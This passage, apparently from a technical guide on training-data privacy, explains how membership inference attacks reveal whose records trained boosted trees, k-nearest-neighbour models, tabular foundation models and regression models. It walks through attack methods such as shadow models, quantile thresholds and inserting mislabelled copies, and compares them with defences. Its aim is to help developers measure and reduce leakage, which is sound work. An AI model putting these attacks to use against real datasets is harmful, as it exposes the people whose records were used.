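Depth doesn't fully explain the leakage, though. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty let their single decision tree and random forest grow to a depth of 10, yet XGBoost, with a depth of only 6, had a higher ratio than both on Churn, Contraceptive and Customer. The most likely explanation is that deeper trees can describe smaller groups of people, and that boosting repeatedly uses this ability on records it hasn't fitted yet.

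Small trees can also make boosting less accurate. In the 2015 experiments, after 250 rounds, AdaBoost with one-test trees disagreed with the best possible classifier on 141 of 1,000 new records, compared with 116 for AdaBoost with large trees, which had the larger footprint. According to *Private Boosted Decision Trees via Smooth Re-Weighting* (2022), trees of depth 3 to 7 generally make boosting more accurate when the developer doesn't need differential privacy. Under strict differential privacy, however, the paper's boosted one-test trees were more accurate than the other private methods tested, simpler, or both. A developer who needs strong protection may therefore lose little accuracy by keeping the trees tiny.

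### Attacks at three depths

Niu and colleagues attacked gradient boosting classifiers and varied only the tree depth. They trained the classifiers on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records with 100 customer profiles, using 250 rounds, a learning rate of 0.1 and a random 20% of the records for each tree. They compared their own pairwise attack, PL-MIA, with RMIA and LiRA on the same target and shadow models. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%.

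| Maximum depth | PL-MIA: AUC | RMIA: AUC | LiRA: AUC | PL-MIA: TPR | RMIA: TPR | LiRA: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9436 | 0.9423 | 0.9379 | 6.2% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.9871 | 0.9861 | 0.9847 | 23.6% | 19.7% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 0.9914 | 0.9904 | 0.9893 | 31.3% | 23.1% | 3.8% |

Even at depth 3, all three attacks almost always rank a member above a non-member. The AUC is so close to its maximum that it barely changes from depth 5 to depth 7, but the share of members that PL-MIA finds rises by about a third. Depth has a larger effect at an FPR of zero, where the attacker accepts only scores above every non-member's in the test. There, PL-MIA found 3.3% of members at depth 3 and 21.9% at depth 7, while RMIA rose from 2.5% to 12.4% and LiRA from 0.4% to 0.8%. At depth 7, the results for both PL-MIA and RMIA varied by about six points between targets, so PL-MIA's lead over RMIA is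 less certain than the effect of depth.

A developer who audits boosted trees with only LiRA would conclude that a depth of 7 is about as safe as a depth of 5. But at depth 7, LiRA found about an eighth as many members as PL-MIA, even though its AUC is within a percentage point of the other attacks' at every depth. One possible reason is that the bell curves it fits suit neural networks better than sums of tree leaves.

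Zarifzadeh and colleagues had earlier tested RMIA on boosted trees with the same settings, also at three depths, but with only two shadow models, one trained with the record and one without it. RMIA found more members than the other attacks at every false positive rate, and about ten times as many at a rate of zero. An attacker therefore doesn't need much computing power for this kind of target. The same researchers also attacked neural networks on Purchase-100, using 254 shadow models. RMIA's AUC was 0.839, well below what Niu and colleagues measured for RMIA on boosted trees of depth 3, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

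The boosted trees that Zarifzadeh and colleagues trained classified only 53% of new shoppers correctly, far fewer than the neural network of Zhao and colleagues on a similar task. Few developers would deploy boosted trees that do so much worse than a neural network, so although the attacks on Purchase-100 are good evidence for the effect of depth, they don't reliably show how much a typical boosted classifier leaks.

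### Boosted trees with tuned settings

It is better to test attacks on classifiers that someone has tried to make accurate. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, trained boosted trees with CatBoost and chose the settings by five-fold cross-validation, which favors settings that work well on records held out of training. Four of their tables came from the public repository OpenML and had about 5,000 records each. Four more came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for New York and had about 20,000 records each.

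Their attack replaces the shadow models with one extra model. The attacker collects people who were not in the training data and records the target's confidence in each one's true label. The attacker then trains a model to predict, from a person's features, a confidence threshold that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. The training loss penalizes a threshold that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. If the target's confidence on Ms Novak's record is above her threshold, the attacker guesses that she was a member. The attacker doesn't have to know what kind of classifier the target is.

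The table shows the share of accusations that were correct, where 50% is no better than guessing. The false positive rate was 1% on the OpenML tables and 0.5% on the census tables. The last column follows from the precision formula, assuming equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Dataset | LiRA, 64 shadow models: precision | Quantile attack: precision | Quantile attack: members found |
|---|---|---|---|
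| OpenML 361057 | 82.7% | 83.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenML 361064 | 90.3% | 88.1% | 7.4% |
| OpenML 361067 | 89.5% | 87.4% | 6.9% |
| OpenML 361070 | 79.6% | 86.5% | 6.4% |
| Census: health coverage | 69.2% | 67.3% | 1.0% |
| Census: income | 50.2% | 56.4% | 0.6% |
| Census: travel time | 65.6% | 64.0% | 0.9% |
| Census: moving house | 65.3% | 85.3% | 2.9% |

Tuning did not eliminate the leakage. On the four small tables, more than four out of five records flagged as training data were flagged correctly, and a careful developer might well have deployed these classifiers. The Purchase-100 experiments can't show that leakage persists after tuning, because a critic could blame badly chosen settings. Cross-validation selects for accuracy, not privacy, so it will choose deeper trees if they predict better.

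But the tuned classifiers leaked far less. The quantile attack found 5% to 7% of members on the OpenML tables while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. On Purchase-100, PL-MIA found 31% at depth 7 while wrongly flagging one non-member in 10,000. Some of this difference must come from the data rather than the tuning, since the census tasks have two classes and Purchase-100 has 100. On census income, neither attack did much better than guessing.

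If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, the precision of 83.4% on the first OpenML table would fall to about 5%. The figures are also rough, because 1% of the non-members in a table of 5,000 records is a few dozen people at most.

### Learning rate, rounds, subsampling and early stopping

Lowering the learning rate from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce Ms Novak's probability after ten trees in the example from 98% to 82%, but about thirty trees would bring it back to 98%. A low learning rate therefore protects her only if the developer doesn't add more trees to compensate, and developers usually do.

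Besides depth and leaf size, Preen and Smith varied the number of trees in XGBoost and found that risk rose with the number of trees. They left the learning rate at its default, so they did not test whether a lower rate with more rounds is safer.

Subsampling, which trains each tree on a random share of the records, should weaken a record's footprint less in boosting than in a forest. In a forest, the trees that omit Ms Novak still vote with full weight. In boosting, a tree that omits her usually leaves much of her error in place, and the next tree that includes her reduces it further. The Purchase-100 classifiers trained each tree on only 20% of the records, but over 250 rounds each member still took part in about 50. Subsampling at this rate didn't prevent the attacks. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the same attack without subsampling, so how much it helped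 is unknown.

Early stopping means holding back some records and ending training when the loss on them stops falling. This should reduce the leak, because any further trees would mostly raise the classifier's confidence on its own training records. None of these experiments tested early stopping separately. Bertran and colleagues used cross-validation, which also judges settings by their results on held-out records, but they chose all the settings together, so we can't tell which ones reduced the leak.

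A developer who wants to reduce a boosted classifier's leakage should therefore start with shallower trees, fewer rounds and larger leaves, because there is direct evidence that these help. They should test whether a lower learning rate, subsampling or early stopping helps on a particular table by running an attack, preferably RMIA or PL-MIA as well as LiRA.

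## What does a k-nearest-neighbour classifier reveal about the records it stores?

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier keeps every training record and compares new people with those records. Anyone with the model file therefore has the training data, but someone who can only send queries often learns little.

### With the model file

If the insurer sends a partner firm its k-nearest-neighbours churn model, it sends a table of about 27,000 customers, with 16 features and an outcome for each. The analyst can search for a row that fits Ms Novak. If he knows ten of her features, he can read the other six and whether she cancelled, none of which membership inference would tell him.

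*How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines as models that contain training data by design. A firm that acquires such a model already holds some of the data "without having to exert any further efforts". If the records are personal data, handing over the model transfers personal data. The guidance is not a statutory code, as the ICO's *About this guidance* explains, so an organisation can comply with the law in other ways.

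K-nearest neighbours normally keeps all of its training records, so the ICO's description of models as containing "some" of the training data fits SVMs better. An SVM stores only its support vectors, the training records near the boundary between the classes or on the wrong side of it. Ms Novak, a long-standing customer who cancelled, is more likely to be among them than a typical customer. A linear SVM can discard these records after training because it needs only one weight per feature, but SVMs with curved boundaries generally have to keep them. Shokri and colleagues note in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that some versions of logistic regression with curved boundaries also keep a small fraction of their training records.

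A stored record can identify someone even without a name. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* gives the example of a pattern of purchases that only one customer has. It also warns that a developer may have to retrain or delete a model to correct or erase a record inside it. This can be expensive for an SVM, but with k-nearest neighbours the developer deletes one row and rebuilds the search index. K-nearest neighbours exposes the most to someone who has the model file, but it is also one of the easiest classifiers to remove a person from, provided that nobody else has a copy.

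### With queries only

When an attacker queries the classifier with a member's record, the closest stored record is that same record, at a distance of zero, and it adds one vote for its own label. For a non-member, all k votes come from other people's records.

Here, the classifier stores the eight invented customers from the decision tree example and measures the distance between them by age and years with the insurer. With k = 5, the records nearest to Ms Novak are her own, G, E, F and C. Two of these five customers cancelled, so the classifier gives her a 40% probability of cancelling. Without her record, D becomes the fifth neighbour and the probability falls to 20%. The predicted label is "stay" in both cases, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot tell whether her record is stored. With k = 1, removing her record changes the label from "cancel" to "stay".

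To see how much difference one vote makes on average, suppose there are two classes and the features carry no information about them, so that each of the other neighbours agrees with the person's label with probability 1/2.

- With k = 1, the classifier is always right about members, because their own record is the only one that votes. It is right about non-members half the time.
- With k = 5, a member needs two of the other four neighbours to agree, which happens in 11 of 16 equally likely cases. A non-member needs three out of five, which happens half the time. The vulnerability ratio is (11/16)/(1/2) = 1.375.

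For any odd k, the classifier is right about a member with probability

1/2 + C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2) / 2^k

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items out of n. For k = 5 the second term is 6/32. The table also gives the accuracy of the gap attack.

| k | Right about members | Right about non-members | Vulnerability ratio | Gap attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 2.00 | 75.0% |
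| 3 | 75.0% | 50% | 1.50 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 50% | 1.38 | 59.4% |
| 11 | 62.3% | 50% | 1.25 | 56.2% |
| 25 | 58.1% | 50% | 1.16 | 54.0% |
| 101 | 54.0% | 50% | 1.08 | 52.0% |

For larger values of k, the members' advantage roughly halves each time k quadruples. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first few neighbours, and raising k from 25 to 101 adds only a little.

Real features do carry information, so let q be the probability that another neighbour agrees. With k = 5, a person's own vote changes the predicted label only if exactly two of the other four neighbours agree and the neighbour that the record displaced would have disagreed. This happens with probability

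6q²(1 − q)³

That is 19% when q is 0.5, but 0.5% when q is 0.9, because a typical customer's neighbours would have produced the right label anyway. It is 4% when q is 0.1, because the other neighbours outvote an unusual customer. When it returns only labels, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier can hide the unusual customers whom a fully grown tree exposes.

Class probabilities remove much of this protection. Suppose a share s of the k votes goes to the person's true label. If the votes are independent, the likelihood of that share for a member divided by its likelihood for a non-member is simply

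s / q

For a typical customer with a q of 0.95, the ratio never exceeds about 1.05, whatever k is. For an unusual customer with a q of 0.1, a share of two fifths makes the odds of membership four times as high. A share of zero rules membership out, because a member always gets at least their own vote. With k = 5, non-members like this customer get a share of zero 59% of the time. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the share is above zero is right in about 80% of cases, compared with 52% for an attacker who sees only labels. The attacker needs to know q, but can estimate it from the person's neighbours in a sample of the same population.

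### Weighting the votes by distance

In scikit-learn's distance-weighted version of the classifier, each neighbour's vote counts in inverse proportion to its distance from the query. If any stored records match the query exactly, only their votes count. The classifier therefore gives each training record's true label a probability of 1 at any k, as it would with k = 1, unless another record has identical features and a different label.

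In the example, Ms Novak's probability of cancelling is now 100% with her record stored and 8% without it. The attacker doesn't need her exact details. If he enters her age as 59 instead of 58, the probabilities still differ, at 63% and 8%.

Distance weighting could also help an attacker who doesn't have the record. Around an unusual customer, the probability of that customer's label rises towards 1 as the query approaches the stored record. An attacker could start from a rough guess and adjust the features step by step to increase that probability. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty similarly suggest that consistently correct predictions within a small neighbourhood are strong evidence of a training record there. This evidence is convincing only where the classes mix, because in a region where nearly everyone stays, the classifier will be right about nearly everyone, whether or not their records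 are stored.

### Why two studies with five neighbours disagree

Truex and colleagues used k = 5, as did Sadhukhan and Chakraborty. The first study's attack rarely did much better than guessing, while the second study put k-nearest neighbours in its vulnerable group. The calculation above explains how both findings can be right. With uninformative features, the same classifier has a vulnerability ratio of 1.375, which looks serious, but a gap attack accuracy of only 59.4%.

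More classes widen this difference. With three equally common classes and uninformative features, a classifier with k = 5 that breaks ties at random correctly classifies 5/9 of members and 1/3 of non-members. The ratio of these accuracies is 1.67, but the gap attack is right only 61% of the time. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty's ratio of 1.46 on Contraceptive, which has three classes, is well below 1.67.

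The choice of performance measure matters even more on the insurance data, where Sadhukhan and Chakraborty used average precision. About 10.5% of these customers left. If the features again carried no information, accuracy would be only one percentage point higher on training records than on new ones, a ratio of 1.01. But each leaver in the training data gets at least one vote for leaving, so the classifier ranks these leavers far higher than it would rank new ones. Its average precision would be about 0.32 on training records and 0.105 on new ones, a ratio of 3. With informative features, the ratio should fall between these two, as the measured 1.56 does.

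The two studies agree that stored records leave almost no footprint when the data are handwritten digits. A digit's neighbours nearly always show the same digit, so one extra vote hardly matters.

Sadhukhan and Chakraborty don't say how they weighted the votes, but their results suggest equal weights. With distance weighting, training accuracy would be about 100%, so the ratio of training to test accuracy on Contraceptive, 1.46, would mean a test accuracy of about 68%. XGBoost's ratio of 1.82 on the same data means its test accuracy was at most 55%, and k-nearest neighbours is unlikely to have beaten it by 13 points.

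They also tried to reduce the footprint by coarsening the data before training. One method replaces each feature with 1 if it is at or above the average and 0 if below. On the insurance data, the ratio for k-nearest neighbours fell from 1.56 to 0.97. A likely reason is that many customers now look identical, so a member's own record is one of several at distance zero and may not be among the five that vote. According to their combined index of privacy and performance, the classifier also lost about a fifth of its average precision on new records. Coarsening doesn't fully protect the file either, since an attacker who knows the feature averages can convert Ms Novak's details in the same way and look for a match.

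### Tabular foundation models

Some newer classifiers also need the training table whenever they make a prediction. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, is a large neural network that has learned from millions of simulated tables how to predict a missing column. The insurer supplies its labelled customer table, called the context, together with the new customers, and the network returns predictions in a single pass, without any training on the insurer's data. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* that both models must keep the context rows, or unprotected representations of them, for later predictions. A company that gives somebody a ready-to-use TabPFN classifier is therefore in much the same position as one that hands over a k-nearest-neighbours model.

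*TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether queries reveal which records are in the context, called members. It considered four kinds of attacker, which differ in whether they see probabilities or only labels and whether they can add rows to the context. Each attack used 128 shadow contexts, half of which contained the record in question, and scored the target's response as LiRA does.

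- The attacker who sees only labels adds random noise to the record and measures how often the prediction stays the same. Members' predictions tend to be more stable.
- The attacker who sees probabilities runs LiRA on the probability of the true label.
- The attacker who sees labels and can add rows inserts copies of the record with the wrong label and counts how many it takes to change the prediction. Members need more.
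- The attacker who sees probabilities and can add rows inserts 20 mislabelled copies and then runs LiRA.

The table gives averages over five small datasets.

| Attacker sees | Attacker can add rows | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | No | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| Probabilities | No | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| Labels | Yes | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| Probabilities | Yes | 0.96 | 75.4% |

A distance-weighted k-nearest-neighbours classifier is a simple example of why the mislabelled copies help. Without them, a typical customer who stayed gets a probability near 1 for "stay" whether or not the classifier has stored the record. Suppose the attacker adds one copy of the record with the label "cancel". The probability of "stay" is then 50% if the original is also stored, because two records at distance zero disagree, and 0 if it is not. The copy outweighs the records of similar people, so the probability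 depends only on whether the person's own record is there. A foundation model combines the context rows in a far more complicated way, but Wahdany and colleagues explain their attack by the same contrast.

The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | AUC, no copies | TPR at 1% FPR, no copies | AUC, 20 copies | TPR at 1% FPR, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.66 | 4.7% | 1.00 | 99.8% |
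| Blood Transfusion | 0.60 | 1.1% | 0.83 | 15.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.68 | 6.6% | 1.00 | 98.2% |
| Vehicle | 0.98 | 64.3% | 1.00 | 96.8% |
| KC1 | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0.96 | 67.0% |

The five TPRs without copies average 17.3%, but Wahdany and colleagues give 9.9% in their main results and don't explain the difference. Whichever figure is right, most of the average comes from Vehicle.

The results without copies are the relevant ones for the insurer's partner firm, because the strongest attack would require the analyst to get 20 false policies with Ms Novak's details and the wrong outcome into the insurer's table. Such an attack is a realistic risk where outsiders contribute records, for instance when several companies pool their data.

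Without copies, LiRA still found 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1% on the Adult income data, which has 48,842 records, and 8.6% on a table of 45,211 bank customers. Large tables therefore don't remove the risk. Attacks that apply one threshold to every record did much worse on the five small datasets, with an AUC of at most 0.55.

Alrawajfeh and colleagues looked at individual people instead of averages. They used 1,014 records on the health risks of pregnant women and built 4,000 contexts of 507 records each, with every woman's record in exactly half of them. For each record, they measured how accurately an attacker could use the model's confidence alone to tell the contexts that included it from those that didn't. For the most exposed records, accuracy was close to 100% against both TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. This doesn't mean that most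 of the women were this exposed.

A foundation model may also store records in its weights if its developer has fine-tuned it on real tables. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, tested for this separately by using a context made up of copies of the record in question, one with each possible label. This context doesn't reveal the true label, so a model that still favours that label must be relying on its weights. They found signs of memorization on eight of ten tasks, with an AUC of up to 0.67, but only after training repeatedly on the same fixed rows of a single task. Under realistic training, these signs largely disappeared. They tested only one model, and others may behave differently, but for now the context table looks like the larger risk.

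### What do the private versions cost?

TabPATE, the defence that Wahdany and colleagues propose, replaces the real context with an artificial one:

1. The developer splits the private table into separate parts and gives each part to its own copy of the foundation model.
2. The developer generates artificial customers from the known range of each feature.
3. The copies vote on each artificial customer's label. The developer adds random noise to the votes and keeps the label only if the copies agree strongly enough.
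4. The artificial customers and their labels become the context for all future predictions.

Ms Novak's record can influence only one copy's vote, so the noise can hide its effect. The result satisfies differential privacy, apart from a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. The real records are no longer needed to make predictions.

TabPATE loses more accuracy when its privacy guarantee is stricter. Wahdany and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class, so guessing scores 50% with two classes. Over five datasets, TabPFN scored 76.7% with the real context, while TabPATE scored 71.2% at an ε of 10 and 55.6% at an ε of 1, which is not far above guessing. An ε of 10 is a very weak formal guarantee, since it allows one record to make a result about 22,000 times as likely. In practice, though, LiRA did little better than guessing against TabPATE on German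 Credit at either setting.

The loss in balanced accuracy also varies between tables. At an ε of 10, accuracy on Adult started at 78.1% and ended between 77.5% and 78.1%. On a table of electricity data it fell from 85.8% to about 74%, and on Madelon from 90.7% to about 53%. A developer can't assume the average loss of 5.5 points will apply to their own data.

Alrawajfeh and colleagues built the protection into the foundation model. Their model, PrivTab, limits how much each row can contribute, adds noise, and compresses the context into a small summary. The insurer can then delete the rows and share the summary, so the design also protects against someone who has the file. The model was trained on simulated tables that had passed through the same noisy step, so it learned to make predictions from noisy summaries.

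On 33 datasets, PrivTab was more accurate than private logistic regression and private neural networks when the privacy guarantee was moderate or strong. Under weak guarantees, the neural networks caught up. PrivTab also took about ten milliseconds to fit a table, while the others needed minutes. The main comparison is with other private classifiers and ordinary logistic regression, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an insurer would lose by switching from TabPFN.

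The researchers express the strength of the guarantee as a number μ, where smaller means more private. No attack on a single record can have an AUC above

Φ(μ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At the strictest setting they tested, 0.05, the limit is 0.51. At 0.4 it is 0.61, and at the loosest, 1.6, it is 0.87. The guarantee also assumes that each person has only one row, so an insurer that keeps a separate row for every policy would have to merge each customer's rows or accept weaker protection.

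## When do logistic regression and neural networks leak?

Multiclass logistic regression is a neural network without hidden layers. It has one weight for each combination of feature and class, plus a constant for each class. How much either kind of classifier leaks depends largely on how many weights it has per training record. With thousands of records per weight, one person's record can barely change the trained model, but with several weights per record, the model can fit individual people's records.

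### How far one record moves its own prediction

The effect is easiest to see in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose an insurer predicts each customer's claims for next year without using any features. The best prediction is the average claim, and each of the n customers pulls that average 1/n of the way towards their own figure. Adding features gives each record more pull. Statisticians call this pull the record's leverage, h. It is the amount by which the prediction for a record rises when the record's own value rises by 1. The leverages of all the training records add up to the number of weights p, so the average leverage is

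p / n

Leverage also determines how much smaller the error on a record becomes when the model trains on it:

error with the record = (1 − h) · error without the record

The insurance model has 17 weights, one for each of the 16 features plus a constant, and about 27,000 training records, so the average leverage is 17/27,000, or about 0.0006. At that leverage, if a model trained without Ms Novak's record underestimates her claims by €1,000, a model trained with it underestimates them by about €999. With 34 training records, the average leverage would be 0.5, and including her record would halve the error. With 17, it would be 1, and the model would reproduce every training value exactly.

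Leverage depends only on the features, so it is highest for people with extreme feature values. For the eight invented customers, we can predict cancellation (1 or 0) from years with the insurer. Customer A, who joined a year ago, has a leverage of 0.38, and Ms Novak has 0.24. But adding A's record to the training data only moves the prediction for A from 0.92 to 0.95, because a model trained on the other customers already predicts that newcomers cancel. Adding Ms Novak's record moves her prediction from −0.06 to 0.20. A record moves its own prediction a lot only if it has enough leverage and a model trained on the other records predicts it badly.

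The attacker has to detect this movement against the ordinary variation between models trained on different customers. If p is much smaller than n, a prediction varies between models by about √(p/n) times the typical error. A record with a typical error moves its own prediction by p/n times that error, or about √(p/n) standard deviations. For the insurance table this is 0.025 standard deviations, so even the best possible attack on a typical record would be right only about 50.5% of the time.

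Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022), in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, worked out the corresponding rule for logistic regression with two classes. Let z be the logit that the model gives a record, y its label (1 or 0) and p̂ the probability it receives after training. In the limit of many records and many weights,

z with the record = z without the record + c · (y − p̂)

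Here c plays the same role as leverage. It is small when there are few weights per record and grows as weights are added. In simulations with 500 training records, the spread of outputs closely matched the prediction. The table applies the rule to two hypothetical customers and shows the probability the model gives each one's true label.

| c | Unusual customer | Typical customer |
|---|---|---|
| Record not in the training data | 12% | 88% |
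| 0.02 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 23% | 89% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 20 | 82% | 95% |

### Why attacks on logistic regression range from chance to 90%

Truex and colleagues' attacks on logistic regression were right 50.2% of the time on Adult and 90.2% on Purchases-100. Adult has 14 features and two classes, so the model needs only 15 weights. The shopping data in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* has 600 yes-or-no features, so a model with 100 classes needs 60,100 weights. Truex and colleagues built their shopping datasets in a similar way, and the table assumes that these also have 600 features. They held out a tenth of each sample, which left about 9,000 records for training.

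| Dataset | Weights | Weights per training record | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15 | 0.002 | 50.2% |
| Purchases-10 | 6,010 | 0.7 | 66.8% |
| MNIST | 10,250 | 1.1 | 54.4% |
| Purchases-20 | 12,020 | 1.3 | 80.5% |
| Purchases-50 | 30,050 | 3.3 | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,730 | 3.4 | 67.4% |
| Purchases-100 | 60,100 | 6.7 | 90.2% |

On the shopping data, the attack's accuracy rises steadily with the number of weights per record. Adult would still have the fewest weights per record even if the researchers had turned its categories into about a hundred yes-or-no columns, since there would be about 90 records per weight. Where the shopping data has the most weights per record, logistic regression has enough weights to fit almost every shopper, as it did in the similar experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

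The two image datasets leak less than their weight counts suggest. Only features that carry separate information add to leverage, and neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. Many pixels at the edge of MNIST's images are black for almost every digit, so their weights can't help identify a particular training image. Digits are also easy to classify, so there is little error to correct during training.

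The count also fits the low ratios that Sadhukhan and Chakraborty found for logistic regression. Their largest model relative to its data, for Optdigits, had 650 weights for about 4,500 training records, or 0.14 per record. A company with a few dozen features and thousands of customers also has few weights per record. That number rises towards the level of Purchases-100 if the company adds a column for every product or postcode, or predicts one of a hundred categories instead of two.

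### Why naive Bayes barely moves

Naive Bayes stores at least one number for every combination of feature and class, so on Purchases-100 it has about as many numbers as logistic regression. Yet the attack on it was right only 57.6% of the time, because the two classifiers learn their numbers differently. Logistic regression adjusts all its weights together until the errors on its training records are small. Naive Bayes doesn't use errors in training and instead computes each number as a simple summary of one feature within one class, such as the share of a class's shoppers who bought a certain product. As Truex and colleagues explain, one record changes such a summary only slightly if the class has enough records.

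These small changes can add up, however. Naive Bayes scores a class by adding the logarithms of the relevant shares. If a class has m training records and there are d yes-or-no features, including a person's record raises the score of their own class by about

d / m

on average. Purchases-10 has roughly 900 training records per class, so the rise is about 0.7. Purchases-100 has roughly 90, so it is about 6.7. This probably explains why the attack improves from 51.0% to 57.6% between the two.

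A rise of 6.7 would still be large in logistic regression. In naive Bayes it often makes no visible difference, because the classifier treats related purchases as independent evidence. Nappies, wipes and baby food, for example, count as three separate pieces of evidence for the same profile. Class scores can therefore be dozens of points apart, and the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 with or without the record. This hides the record from an attacker who sees only the probabilities, but not from one who can read the stored shares and already knows most of the other records.

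### What happens when there are more weights than records

A model with more weights than training records can fit every record exactly and still predict well, which is why developers build such models. In *Parameters or Privacy*, Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) calculated how much such models leak about their training data in linear regression. They assumed that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that the true value is a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

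The attacker in their analysis knows a person's features and sees the prediction but does not know the true value. An attacker who knew the true value could identify every member of the training set by its zero error. For a member, the model returns the recorded value, noise included, so predictions for members vary as much as real values do. Predictions for other people shrink towards zero as the number of weights grows. A very high or low prediction then suggests that the model was trained on that person's data.

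When far more features are available than the model uses, the variance of members' predictions is p/n − 1 times that of non-members' predictions, where p is the number of weights and n is the number of training records. At two weights per record, the variances are equal and the attacker learns nothing. As the number of weights per record rises further, the difference grows without limit.

Penalising large weights (ridge regularisation or weight decay), which many developers would try in response, makes the leak worse in this setting. The penalty shrinks predictions for members, but it shrinks those for non-members even more. In the formulas, the variance ratio rises from p/n − 1 to p/n + 1 in the limit of a very strong penalty. The table shows how often the best possible attack of this kind would be right if half of the candidates were members.

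| Weights per record | No penalty | Very strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 58% | 66% |
| 5 | 66% | 70% |
| 11 | 75% | 77% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

The harm is largest when the model has only a few weights per record, and it disappears when the model is so large that the attack works anyway.

The calculation covers one artificial kind of data, but Tan and colleagues also ran simulations with three other kinds. One fitted a curve to a patient's blood glucose over time, and the attacker wants to know whether the patient visited the hospital on a certain day. Exposure again rose with the number of weights once there were clearly more weights than records. Using fewer features reduced exposure but made the predictions worse. Adding random noise to the predictions for non-members gave almost exactly the same trade-off.

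Tan and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about penalties in logistic regression. They assumed that the attacker knows the true label, and that the data has a few features that determine the label and many very weak ones that are irrelevant to it. Training can use the weak features to memorise odd labels without harming predictions for new people. They proved that, for any fixed penalty, a simple loss threshold separates members from non-members perfectly in the limit as the number of weights per record grows. But for a model of a given size, a stronger penalty reduced the attacker's advantage. When they raised the penalty along with the number of weights, the larger model was more accurate and less exposed than the smaller one.

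The two results differ partly because the attackers know different things. An attacker who knows the true value can exploit a perfect fit, which a penalty prevents. An attacker who doesn't know it relies on how widely the predictions spread, which a penalty can make more revealing. A penalty that narrows the gap between training and test accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily protect people.

### Adding neurons and layers

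Sadhukhan and Chakraborty varied the number of neurons in a neural network with one hidden layer from 4 to 128, and separately varied the number of hidden layers from one to eight. On the Churn, Contraceptive and Customer datasets, the vulnerability ratio rose with both. On Body and Optdigits, it did not change with either.

Their main comparison shows how large the effect can be. The shallow network has one layer of 16 neurons, and the deep one has eight layers of 128, 64, 32, 32, 16, 16, 8 and 8 neurons. The weight counts in the table follow from these designs and the dataset sizes. The counts for Customer are ranges because Sadhukhan and Chakraborty report 6,620 records but list class sizes that add up to 4,567.

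| Dataset | Shallow: weights per record | Shallow: ratio | Deep: weights per record | Deep: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.5 | 2.43 |
| Contraceptive | 0.2 | 1.03 | 12 | 1.40 |
| Customer | 0.2–0.3 | 1.03 | 4–6 | 1.72 |
| Body | 0.02 | 1.01 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| Optdigits | 0.3 | 1.00 | 4.6 | 1.05 |

None of the shallow networks has more than about 0.3 weights per record, and none has a noticeable footprint by this measure. The deep networks have far more weights per record, but they don't always memorise people's data. The deep network for Optdigits has about nine times as many weights per record as the one for Churn, yet almost no gap. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty attribute the difference to uneven class sizes, which only Churn, Contraceptive and Customer have. With five datasets, this is hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation that handwritten digits are easy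 to tell apart.

A low ratio on Optdigits also doesn't prove that the deep network is safe. Its confidence may still reveal which records it was trained on, and Sadhukhan and Chakraborty didn't attack it.

### Neural networks and boosted trees on the same shoppers

Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked a neural network and boosted trees on Purchase-100. The network had hidden layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 neurons, which makes about 487,000 weights for 25,000 training records, or 19 per record. It classified every training record and 83.4% of new ones correctly, so the gap attack would be right 58% of the time. The boosted trees classified only about 53% of new records correctly, so their gap could be as large as 47 points, which would make the gap attack right almost 74% of the time.

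The table gives the AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 0.01% that Zarifzadeh and colleagues report for stronger attacks on the network.

| Shadow models | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: TPR | RMIA: AUC | RMIA: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 | 0.20% | 0.778 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 0.776 | 0.63% | 0.819 | 1.58% |
| 254 | 0.832 | 1.99% | 0.839 | 2.56% |

A loss threshold without shadow models had an AUC of 0.666 and found no members at this false positive rate. Even the strongest attack found only about one member in 40. In separate experiments by Niu and colleagues on boosted trees, RMIA found 4.7% to 23.1% of members, depending on tree depth. The network was therefore the better choice for both accuracy and privacy, although it had enough weights to fit every shopper many times over. This comparison used one dataset and one choice of settings for each classifier, and better-tuned trees might have narrowed the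 difference.

The older finding that neural networks leaked less than decision trees on most of the datasets tested is weak evidence, because many of the supposed neural networks may have been other kinds of model. For Adult, MNIST and the shopping data with 10, 20 and 50 classes, Truex and colleagues took their figures from attacks on models built by Google's service, reported in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Outsiders could not see what kind of model Google used. Only the CIFAR-10 model was certainly a neural network.

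### Training time, penalties and early stopping

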